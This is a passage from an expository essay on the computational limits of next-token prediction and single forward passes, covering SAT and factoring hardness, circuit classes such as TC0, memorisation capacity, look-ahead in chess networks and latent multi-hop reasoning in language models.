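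*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes this precise for sentences that state a number and then its two prime factors. The paper assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of the products of two large random primes. A program can produce such sentences with exactly the right probabilities in polynomial time. But for long enough numbers, the output of any ordinary next-token model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the program's output. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same event. A distance of 0 means the sources are identical, and 1 means they never produce the same output.

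A model's output can be far from the target even if all its arithmetic is correct. For example, the model could write only multiples of 61, for which the factors are easy to find. Its output would still look nothing like the target, where the factors are random hundred-digit primes. Similarly, a model can easily write a formula and then a solution if it uses only formulas that are true when every variable is true. It can't limit itself in this way if the formulas have to come from a source that somebody else has chosen.

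Factoring is one case of a general rule. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove the same for every one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a model could write f(x) followed by x, for random x and with roughly the right probabilities, anyone could reverse f by giving the model f(x) and reading the continuation. Their proof also covers models that can only draw the next token at random without being able to compute its probability, whereas the theorems of Lin and colleagues are about models that can compute the probability of each next token.

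They also work out how much a private memory would help. If a model could carry k bits from one token to the next outside the text, a model without that memory could imitate it by being about 2^k times as large. Ten private bits therefore help no more than making the model roughly a thousand times larger. A memory large enough to store p and q would remove the difficulty completely.

Generating the text in a different order also removes the obstacle. An insertion model, such as the Insertion Transformer of 2019, can add a token anywhere in the text, so it can write the factors first and then insert the product before them. Arnon and colleagues prove that some outputs that are easy for an ordinary program remain hard even for insertion models, but their proof needs a stronger assumption.

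### Predicting text and producing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) also uses a list of products and factors. He argues, against people who expect otherwise, that next-token training can make a model more capable than the humans who wrote its training text. His example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model has to factor the products to predict the list well.

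Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from texts, each followed by its original text. Making such a list is easy, but predicting the text that follows each hash requires breaking the hash function. Similarly, scientists report what their experiment found, while a model predicting the results section of their paper has to anticipate the finding. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than producing it, and next-token training keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the ability of the people who wrote the text.

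This is compatible with the impossibility results, because training can reward an ability that no model of the permitted size could have. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to factor large numbers either. The post's most disputed claim is that the training task is harder than being an actual human. In the comments, one reader objected that this compares a task with a level of performance, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed and said he meant the post only to rebut the idea that imitators can't surpass the people they imitate.

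A model that can't work out what comes next can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. For example, after a 200-digit product, it can predict that the factor will end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and treat most of the other digits as close to random. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, sees this as how machine learning generally handles complex data. The processes that produce the data often have exact probabilities that are too hard to compute, so the model uses probabilities that it can compute. Lists of factored numbers make up so little of the internet that predicting them badly hardly affects a model's average score.

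### What other kinds of model give up

Lin and colleagues compare next-token models with three alternatives. In the table, parameters are compact if their number grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Scoring means computing how probable a given text is relative to others, and sampling means producing a random text with the right probabilities. The last column describes which sets of strings a model can pick out by giving positive probability to only and all of those strings, assuming that P/poly does not contain NP.

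| Kind of model | Compact parameters | Fast scoring | Fast sampling | Sets it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some of those in P |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All in P, but none that are NP-complete |
| Next-token with hidden text | Yes | No | Yes | All in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

An energy-based model gives a score to a complete text, as the recurrent network with one unit per clause does. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so the model never has to sum over all possible endings. However, unnormalized scores make the model harder to train and to sample from. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, energy-based models predicted new text worse than comparable next-token models. A hybrid, which multiplied the probability a trained next-token model gave to a text by a learned correction, improved predictions slightly on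 all three datasets. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes several newer designs along these lines, including Energy-Based Transformers.

One way to sample from such a model is to have a next-token model write texts until one passes a check. If the next-token model writes random assignments, this takes about 1.5 attempts on average for the formula with 11 solutions out of 16, and about 10^30 for a formula with a hundred variables and a single solution. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by first training the next-token model to pass the check more often. They show that it needs fewer attempts as it gets closer to the target probabilities.

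### Hidden text has to come first

The alternative most like today's reasoning models is a next-token model that writes some text the reader doesn't see. Lin and colleagues use this to produce satisfiable formulas. The model first writes a random assignment, such as 010. It then writes random clauses, each containing at least one literal that is true under this assignment, such as (A2 or not A3) and (not A1). Deleting the assignment leaves a formula that certainly has a solution.

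This process can produce every satisfiable formula and no unsatisfiable one. The visible texts therefore form an NP-complete set, even though each token was easy to generate. However, computing a formula's probability becomes hard, because it is a sum over all the assignments that could have led to that formula.

If the parameters may grow with the length of the text, the method extends to every set in NP. The model writes a random candidate and then a random attempt at a proof that the candidate belongs to the set. If the proof is valid, the model copies the candidate as its visible text. Otherwise, it writes a member of the set that is stored in its parameters.

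Hidden text that comes after the visible text doesn't help the model produce it. If the model writes the formula first and the assignment second, the probability of the formula is the product of the next-token probabilities up to its last symbol. The probabilities of everything the model might write afterwards add up to 1, so they can't change that product. Deleting the later text leaves an ordinary next-token model with the usual limits. In the factoring example, a model that has already written 61 and 53 in hidden text can print [3233, 61, 53] by multiplying and copying. If the hidden text began after 3233, it would have to contain a factoring calculation.

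This construction doesn't help a user who wants a particular formula solved, because the model writes an assignment first and then chooses a formula to suit it. To start from the user's formula, the model would have to find hidden text that leads to exactly that formula, and such text is a satisfying assignment. Pachet and Roy prove more general hardness results for conditioning on later text. A next-token model can easily continue from a given opening. But when it has to fill in the text before a given ending, getting the probabilities exactly right by adjusting one token at a time can require counting the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as SAT.

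### Which premises hold for real systems

One of the argument's six premises is that P/poly does not contain NP. This is a mathematical statement, so no system can violate it, though someone could disprove it. The refutation of ETH does not disprove it. As a reason to believe it, Lin and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, who showed that if it were false, an infinite series of ever harder classes defined on top of NP would collapse to its second level.

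Real systems violate each of the other five premises in some way. The theorems allow inputs of any length, but every real model has a maximum. For any fixed length, a large enough model can have exactly the right probabilities, because it could store them all. The theorems establish that the necessary size or computing time eventually outgrows every polynomial, but they do not establish at what input length this begins to matter.

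The theorems about SAT also concern only the worst case, so a model could solve nearly all the formulas it received without contradicting them. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether their limits apply to most sets of easily checked strings or only to some, and they connect this to open questions about average-case difficulty. The factoring argument is stronger here because it applies to typical products of randomly chosen primes.

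Theorems 1 to 4 require the model to match the probabilities, zeros or rankings of a particular text. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that developers also fine-tune chat models and train them with human feedback, so these models have other objectives too. A user who wants a solution can accept the same one every time. Dropping the matching requirement helps a model that has to invent a puzzle along with its solution, because it can choose a convenient puzzle. It doesn't help a model that has to solve every formula it receives, because this section's opening argument, in which a program runs the model and checks its answer, works with any satisfying assignment. Even a success rate of one in a thousand on every satisfiable formula would be enough for that argument, because the program could run the model several thousand times.

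The argument also assumes that the model does polynomial work per token. Standard transformers do, and a single pass through a fixed number of layers can compute much less than an arbitrary polynomial-time program can. How much less depends on whether the transformer is recognising strings or generating them. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that making a transformer autoregressive can increase what it can express, and that designs equally powerful as recognisers can differ in power when they produce probabilities.

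Systems violate this premise when they call other software. Lin and colleagues mention models that run a solver or a lookahead search before choosing the next symbol, and a chat system with access to tools can pass a formula to a SAT solver. The solver's running time then has to be included in the time taken to produce the answer. Lookahead alone does not necessarily violate the premise. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), a transformer reads several possible continuations before it predicts the next word, which takes polynomial time if the number and length of the continuations are polynomial.

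Cao and Vempala's main theorem is that training a recurrent network of suitable size to minimise next-token error gives a model whose next k tokens no small test can reliably distinguish from the training text. One such test checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula, but the theorem does not guarantee a fast SAT solver. For a fixed accuracy, the network's size grows only in proportion to k²(k + d), where d is the size of the test. However, the bound on its running time includes the factor k × 2^k, raised to a power that itself grows with k. The construction needs this time because it goes through every possible continuation of k tokens.

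The remaining premise is that the model writes nothing between the question and the answer. Reasoning models do write intermediate text, and Lin and colleagues discuss an early form of this under the name "self-talk". Writing out reasoning solves the problem of order, because a model can choose p and q in its reasoning and then print the product first in its answer. For SAT, if the number of tokens grows only polynomially and each takes polynomial work, the whole calculation still takes polynomial time, and a program could run it and check the result as before. A model that solves every formula by writing out its reasoning would therefore need a number of tokens that grows faster than any polynomial.

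## What a larger network buys

A model that has to answer immediately can't work through a hard question by writing more tokens, so its network has to produce the answer alone. A larger network can store more precomputed answers, do more operations in parallel in each layer, or apply more layers in sequence. On SAT, extra storage and width are no longer enough after a few dozen variables at most. Extra layers can handle much larger problems, but of easier kinds.

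### Storing the answers

Lin and colleagues describe a lookup tree that stores precomputed answers and branches on each symbol of the input. If the vocabulary has |V| symbols, a tree for inputs of n symbols has at most about |V|^(n+1) nodes. Finding an answer takes n steps, one per symbol, no matter how long the answer took to compute. The tree isn't compact, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that a compact next-token model can't match the text of formulas and solutions. Each added symbol multiplies the tree's size by |V|. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token inputs.

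*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much GPT-style models can store by training them on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount it has stored is the number of bits by which it shortens an encoding of the data. As the datasets grew, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

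Other measurements are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest model that could recall all of up to 49,920 made-up facts, each linking two names by a relation such as "capital of". With 1,560 facts or more, the smallest models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The paper's main result is that the length of the model's vectors only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, the model also needs one vector for each name, and at the largest size these vectors made up 99% of its parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels.

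Storing N independent yes-or-no answers takes N bits, however a network arranges them. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts, but each of those parameters would need about √N bits of precision.

The differences between these estimates hardly affect the input length a lookup table could cover. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could hold about 10^13 bits, enough to store a yes-or-no answer for every 43-bit input. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the limit would be 41-bit inputs.

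Very few 3-SAT formulas fit into 43 bits. At the phase transition, formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable. Four variables allow 32 different clauses, and there are 566 million ways to choose 17 of them, so a table of all these formulas would fit easily. Five variables allow 80 clauses, and there are about 10^19 ways to choose 21, a million times more than Kimi K3 could store. Treating formulas as the same when they differ only in the names or signs of their variables reduces the number by a factor of at most 3,840, which still leaves about 260 times too many. Yet each formula has only 32 assignments to test, so computing the answer takes far fewer resources than storing it.

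A model can compute the answer here instead of storing it because the answer follows from the formula, but it has to store a random fact. Li (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* between skills, which newer methods fit into fewer parameters, and obscure facts, which still take as many parameters as before. Li tested models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on such facts. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, while the number active per token accounted for only 41%. The experts that Kimi K3 doesn't use for a given token therefore increase how much it can store, but not how much computation it can do for that token.

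### One unit for every assignment

A network with one hidden layer can test every assignment at the same time if it is wide enough. It has one input for each possible clause, set to 1 if the clause is in the formula and 0 otherwise, and one hidden unit for each assignment. Each hidden unit adds up the inputs for the clauses that its assignment makes false, and outputs 1 if the sum is zero and 0 otherwise.

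For the formula (A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4), the unit for 1101 outputs 1. The unit for 0001 outputs 0, because that assignment makes the second clause false. A final unit adds the 16 outputs and gets 11, the number of solutions, so the formula is satisfiable. Eight of the 11 active units belong to assignments in which A1 is true, so the network could also compute the exact next-token probability of 8/11.

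The same connections work for every formula, because the clauses an assignment makes false don't depend on which clauses the formula contains. But n variables need 2^n units. In 3-SAT, an assignment makes exactly one clause false for each choice of three variables, so with 25 variables each unit has 2,300 connections. The 34 million units then have 77 billion connections, each with its own parameter. With 26 variables there are 174 billion connections, more than the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3 uses for each token.

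### How many variables fit into one token

A cleverer arrangement might reuse some of this arithmetic, so a more generous estimate counts operations and ignores connections. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so one with a trillion parameters does about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. At the phase transition, a formula with 33 variables has about 141 clauses and 8.6 billion assignments. If checking a clause takes one operation, checking every clause under every assignment takes 1.2 × 10^12 operations. By this estimate, 33 variables is the most that fits in one token's computation, because 34 would take 2.5 × 10^12 operations.

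A network ten times as large can therefore handle only log2(10), or about 3.3, more variables. The exact gain is slightly smaller because the number of clauses grows too.

A better algorithm lowers the base of the exponential. The last column of the table replaces 2^n steps with 2^(0.4092n), from the best earlier deterministic bound for 3-SAT, still with one operation per clause for each step. The figures are rough because such bounds leave out factors that grow more slowly than the exponential.

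| Parameters in a dense model | Operations per token | Variables, testing every assignment | Variables, at 2^(0.4092n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 2 × 10^9 | 24 | 56 |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 | 33 | 79 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 43 | 102 |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 | 52 | 126 |

With the better algorithm, a tenfold increase in network size adds about eight variables instead of three. The required size still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a network a million times as large as today's largest could handle fewer than twice as many variables.

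None of these figures account for how a network has to arrange its operations, which matters more than the number of operations. In K-Dense's experiment, an ordinary solver took a median of 254 milliseconds on formulas with 100 variables near the transition. That is roughly a billion instructions on a processor that executes a few billion per second, or about half a percent of the operations Kimi K3 performs for one token. A single forward pass therefore contains far more arithmetic than a typical formula of this size requires.

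But the solver runs a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Kimi K3 has only 93 layers for dependent steps. A program can also skip work that turns out to be unnecessary. For example, it can stop testing a random assignment at the first false clause, after checking eight clauses on average. A network with fixed layers does the same arithmetic whether or not the first clause is false.

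### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe the limits of shallow networks with a class of circuits called TC0. As the input gets longer, the number of levels in these circuits stays fixed and the number of gates grows polynomially. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes "and", "or", "not" or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of the inputs are 1.

Majority gates make such circuits good at counting. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate can make it switch on when at least k of its other inputs are 1. If n of these gates share the same n inputs, with one gate for each k from 1 to n, the number of gates that switch on equals the number of ones. A few more levels can determine whether that number is odd, which is enough to predict the lamp in the hidden-parity problem once the player knows which switches matter. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025),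 in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, note that TC0 also covers multiplication, division and sorting.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute anything outside TC0, provided its numbers have only about log n bits for an input of length n, or 20 bits for a million tokens. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Computing scores, turning them into weights, averaging the values and running the feed-forward network are all arithmetic on short numbers, which threshold circuits can do in a fixed number of levels. A fixed number of layers therefore needs only a fixed number of levels. The limit on precision is necessary because a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire input.

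Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the bound is essentially tight, since transformers whose vectors may grow polynomially can compute everything in TC0. Transformers with a constant number of bits can compute only what is in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates and is provably smaller.

In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers of the original encoder–decoder design, with fixed precision and no information about token positions, can recognise texts with exactly five a's but not texts with more a's than b's. The limit comes from rounding. They give the example of a small number format that has no 9 and rounds it to 8. Adding 1 to 8 then changes nothing, so a running count stops growing once it reaches 8.

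The usual example of a task that seems to lie outside TC0 is tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. A person watching five cups only has to remember the current order and update it after each move. But a circuit with a fixed number of levels has to combine all the moves in the same number of steps, however long the list is, and counting the moves isn't enough because their order matters. This task is complete for NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has two inputs and the number of levels grows with log n. If a fixed-depth transformer could do it for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal, which Huang and colleagues say would contradict a widely held conjecture.

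Extra width doesn't change this unless it is enormous. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length, as long as a program with very little memory can compute the weights for each length. The network with one unit per assignment falls outside the theorem only because its width is exponential.

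### Doubling the reach with each layer

A network can combine a list of n moves in about log2 n rounds, so it doesn't need one layer per move. In the first round, it combines the first move with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in parallel. Later rounds combine the results in the same way, so eight moves become four combined moves, then two, then one.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version for regular languages, which are the sets of texts that a reader with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass. A transformer needs at most 4 log2 n + 5 layers for a text of n symbols, with the logarithm rounded up. This makes 32 layers enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers enough for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

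The same trick works for following a chain, and the reach doubles with each layer. Suppose a text states that A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. After one layer, the position for each letter can hold the letter it leads to, so A's position holds B and C's holds D. In the second layer, each position copies the letter held at the position it points to, so A's now holds C and C's holds E. In the third layer, A's position copies E from C's position and has followed four links.

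Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer with log2 k + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down, can follow k links in a task of this kind. Each link goes from a token back to its previous occurrence and then to the token that followed that occurrence. They also trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on texts of 100 tokens. Models with four layers learned to follow up to four links, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns in the trained models closely matched the intermediate results of the doubling method.

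In a graph, a node can have many links. To find whether any path leads from one given node to another, Merrill and Sabharwal use a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. At first, an entry records whether the two nodes are the same or directly linked. The network then marks a pair (i, j) if some node k has both (i, k) and (k, j) marked, which doubles the length of the paths covered. Each doubling takes two layers and the rest of the method takes 18, so 32 layers are enough for a graph of 128 nodes and 80 for one of 2.1 billion, a size they call practically unbounded.

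The input would exceed the model's context limit long before that. The method needs n^3 blank padding tokens to check every k for every pair at once, so a graph with 128 nodes takes about 2.1 million tokens, twice Kimi K3's context. The construction also needs some attention heads that can read later positions, which models that generate text don't have. A method by Sanford and colleagues avoids the padding by using vectors whose length grows as a small power of the input length.

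2-SAT, one version of SAT, reduces to this path problem. Each clause "A or B" gives two links, from "not A" to B and from "not B" to A. A formula has no solution exactly when some variable has a path to its negation and a path back. A network whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of variables can therefore solve 2-SAT in one pass, even though the number of possible assignments is exponential.

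Doubling works less well when a conclusion depends on two premises. "If A then B" and "if B then C" combine into "if A then C", a rule of the same size. But combining "if A and B then C" with "if C and D then E" gives a rule with three premises, and further combinations can keep growing. An ordinary program can easily handle such rules by applying them one at a time until nothing new follows. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, unless NC equals P, transformers with about log n layers can't correctly decide for every set of such rules whether the set is consistent. NC is the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose number of levels grows as some power of log n.

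This affects SAT solvers too, because following the consequences of a guess includes drawing conclusions from rules with several premises. So even the part of a solver's work that involves no guessing may require more layers than a fixed network has.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether trained networks benefit from depth as much as the theory suggests. They trained models to track rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves, and recorded how many moves each model could follow before its accuracy fell below 95%. With vectors of 512 entries, doubling the number of moves a model could follow required 4.8 more layers. With six layers, doubling the length of the vectors added only 7.2 moves.

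According to these fits, following 100 moves takes about 16 layers in the first series, or vectors with about 840,000 entries in the second. The second number is a long extrapolation, since the fit uses four widths and the widest model's vectors had 1,024 entries. Still, the difference is large, and arithmetic grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

### Proofs and conjectures

The constructions above (the lookup tree, the network with one unit per assignment, and the doubling methods) all have proofs, as does the theorem that places fixed-depth transformers inside TC0. But most statements about what such transformers can't do depend on conjectures.

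In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If the two are equal, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough width could compute in one pass anything that a polynomial-time program can. It could also track five objects, because NC1 lies between the two classes. For SAT, we can rely on the more familiar assumption that P does not equal NP. Under that assumption, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can solve SAT for inputs of every length, because everything in TC0 is also in P.

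The evidence that chains need about log k layers rests on a different conjecture, about many computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that these computers need about log n rounds to distinguish one ring of n nodes from two rings of half the size. Sanford and colleagues show that such computers can simulate each layer of a narrow transformer in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower narrow transformer that could follow the chains would refute the conjecture. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) uses the same conjecture to show that, for a range of graph problems, a shallower network would need either vectors that grow in proportion to the input or a number of padding tokens that grows faster than any polynomial.

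Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that recurrent networks need at least k layers to follow k links unless their running memory is very large. Transformers have an advantage on this task because all their positions can exchange information at once.

Some long-standing conjectures about circuits were settled in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The proofs show that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a table of numbers. They don't separate TC0 from NC1, two classes where circuits work on bits and can also use "and",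 "or" and "not".

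## How much search happens inside one forward pass

Even if some setting of the weights could solve a problem in one pass, training may not find it. Chess is the best-studied case. Strong chess programs search, so researchers can check how much of the programs' skill a network reproduces in a single pass.

An engine such as Stockfish starts searching when it receives a position. It tries a move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies, then judges the positions it reaches. More time lets it look further ahead. A network can instead learn from the results of many earlier searches, until it can use its weights to judge quickly which moves are good. This is called amortised search, because the heavy computation happens during training and every later answer draws on it. The network then answers without searching, so giving it extra time doesn't help.

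### Chess from stored judgement

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning after a chess move, as estimated by the engine Stockfish. They took 10 million games from Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, using about 24 years of total computing time. Given a position and a move, the transformers predicted which of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100% contained Stockfish's estimate.

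To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in an average position, and plays the move with the highest prediction. The program therefore compares candidates for the next move outside the network, but any computation about later moves has to happen within a single forward pass.

The largest model earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires every move to be right. Only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain that result. The network also couldn't have stored all of Stockfish's estimates. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold about a billion bits, or one for every 16 estimates.

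The table compares the model with engines that search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero explore possible continuations, called simulations. They use a policy network, which gives each move a probability, to pick promising moves, and a value network to estimate who is winning in the positions that follow. The ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 rating against people.

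| Player | Searches when asked | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

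Search makes Leela 440 Elo points stronger than its value network alone, enough to score about 93% in a match between the two. On puzzles, it cuts failures from 4.1% to 0.4%. But some of the gap between networks and search comes from how researchers train the networks. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) used the same chess setup but spread each training target over neighbouring value ranges instead of assigning it to just one. With this change, the 270-million-parameter model caught up with AlphaZero with 400 simulations on puzzles.

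The model has some weaknesses that a search would avoid. In the training data every forced win counts as 100%, so a checkmate in three moves looks the same as one in five. Because the model has no memory of its previous plan, it can switch between winning plans without finishing any, and sometimes draws or loses. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the model's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed the win. The model also can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition, because its input leaves out earlier positions. A chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

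Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small model while keeping its number of parameters fixed. It solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. If each layer extended the search by one move, 32 layers should have done better than 16. But the deeper models also had narrower layers, so the result is only weak evidence against layer-by-layer search.

### Later moves inside the network

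We can't tell from playing strength alone whether a network looks ahead or recognises familiar patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) therefore examines the internals of Leela's policy network, which chooses a move in one pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

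In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move (the third, counting both players' moves) while it is still choosing the knight move.

The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position that changed the network's preferred move, then copied the vector for one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first. If the right move becomes much less likely, the output must depend on something in that vector.

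The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing its vector in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over 10% of puzzles, setting that single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Jenner and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read the third move from the network's vectors. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

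The strongest evidence for look-ahead comes from heads that connect squares a particular piece can move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's destination square. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece caused a drop of at least the same size in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A network that only recognised a typical knight sacrifice would not need information about the rook's move two moves later.

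But Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that have one clear best line and that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. They didn't test whether Leela compares that line with others. Their results support the claim that Leela follows one line for three moves in positions that require it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. How the network looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

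The network can't search every possible sequence of moves. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 22 billion seven-move sequences, while one pass over the 64 squares takes roughly 14 billion operations. The network can represent only a small selection of lines, and it needs learned judgement to choose them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the solution appears in Leela's middle layers but isn't its final choice. The study attributes these failures to learned preferences that override a working look-ahead mechanism. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to find the right line.

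### Finding a path backwards

Nobody has a complete account of how Leela picks a move, but researchers have come much closer to one for a simpler task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. Given a goal and a shuffled list of the tree's links, the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

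Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The goal is to get from A to E. A solver that starts at A must choose between B and C without knowing which one leads to E, and each further level of the tree doubles the number of endpoints. Starting at E is much easier, because every node has only one parent. E's parent is B and B's parent is A, so the path is A, B, E.

The trained network works backwards. It first collects the two ends of each link at the position of the second node, so for a link from B to E, E's position contains a reference to B. Later layers follow these references towards the root. When the path is too long for the number of layers, the network follows chains from several nodes at once. If that isn't enough, its answer is an informed guess.

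The network therefore doesn't compare endpoints. Backward chaining makes the number of candidates irrelevant, as elimination does in the hidden-parity problem. It works because going backwards never requires a choice, which isn't true of a 3-SAT formula or a chess position.

### Language models that answer immediately

Most of the evidence on large language models is about how often they answer correctly. A common test is the multi-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" If the model can't write anything before answering, it has to find John Lennon in one layer and use that result in a later layer to find Yoko Ono.

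Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the combined answers could not have been in the models' earlier training data. The models could combine two facts that appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed completely when the facts came from separate training documents.

A model may answer a question about real facts correctly by using a shortcut. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "United States" simply because the country's name often appears near hers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

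Newer models can follow longer chains. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, gave each one at least 20 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and told them to answer immediately. Several prompts asked for a chemical element. To find it, a model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and pick the element with that atomic number. These prompts differed only in how they identified Belgrade.

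| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra may do better because it reportedly runs some layers repeatedly, a "looped" design that Raschka discusses. Subramani suggests that this gives the network more chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes and getting better at predicting text both help models reason without written steps.

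These questions test how long a chain a model can follow. They involve little search, because each step has one correct result and the model doesn't have to choose between branches.

### Measuring one pass in human minutes

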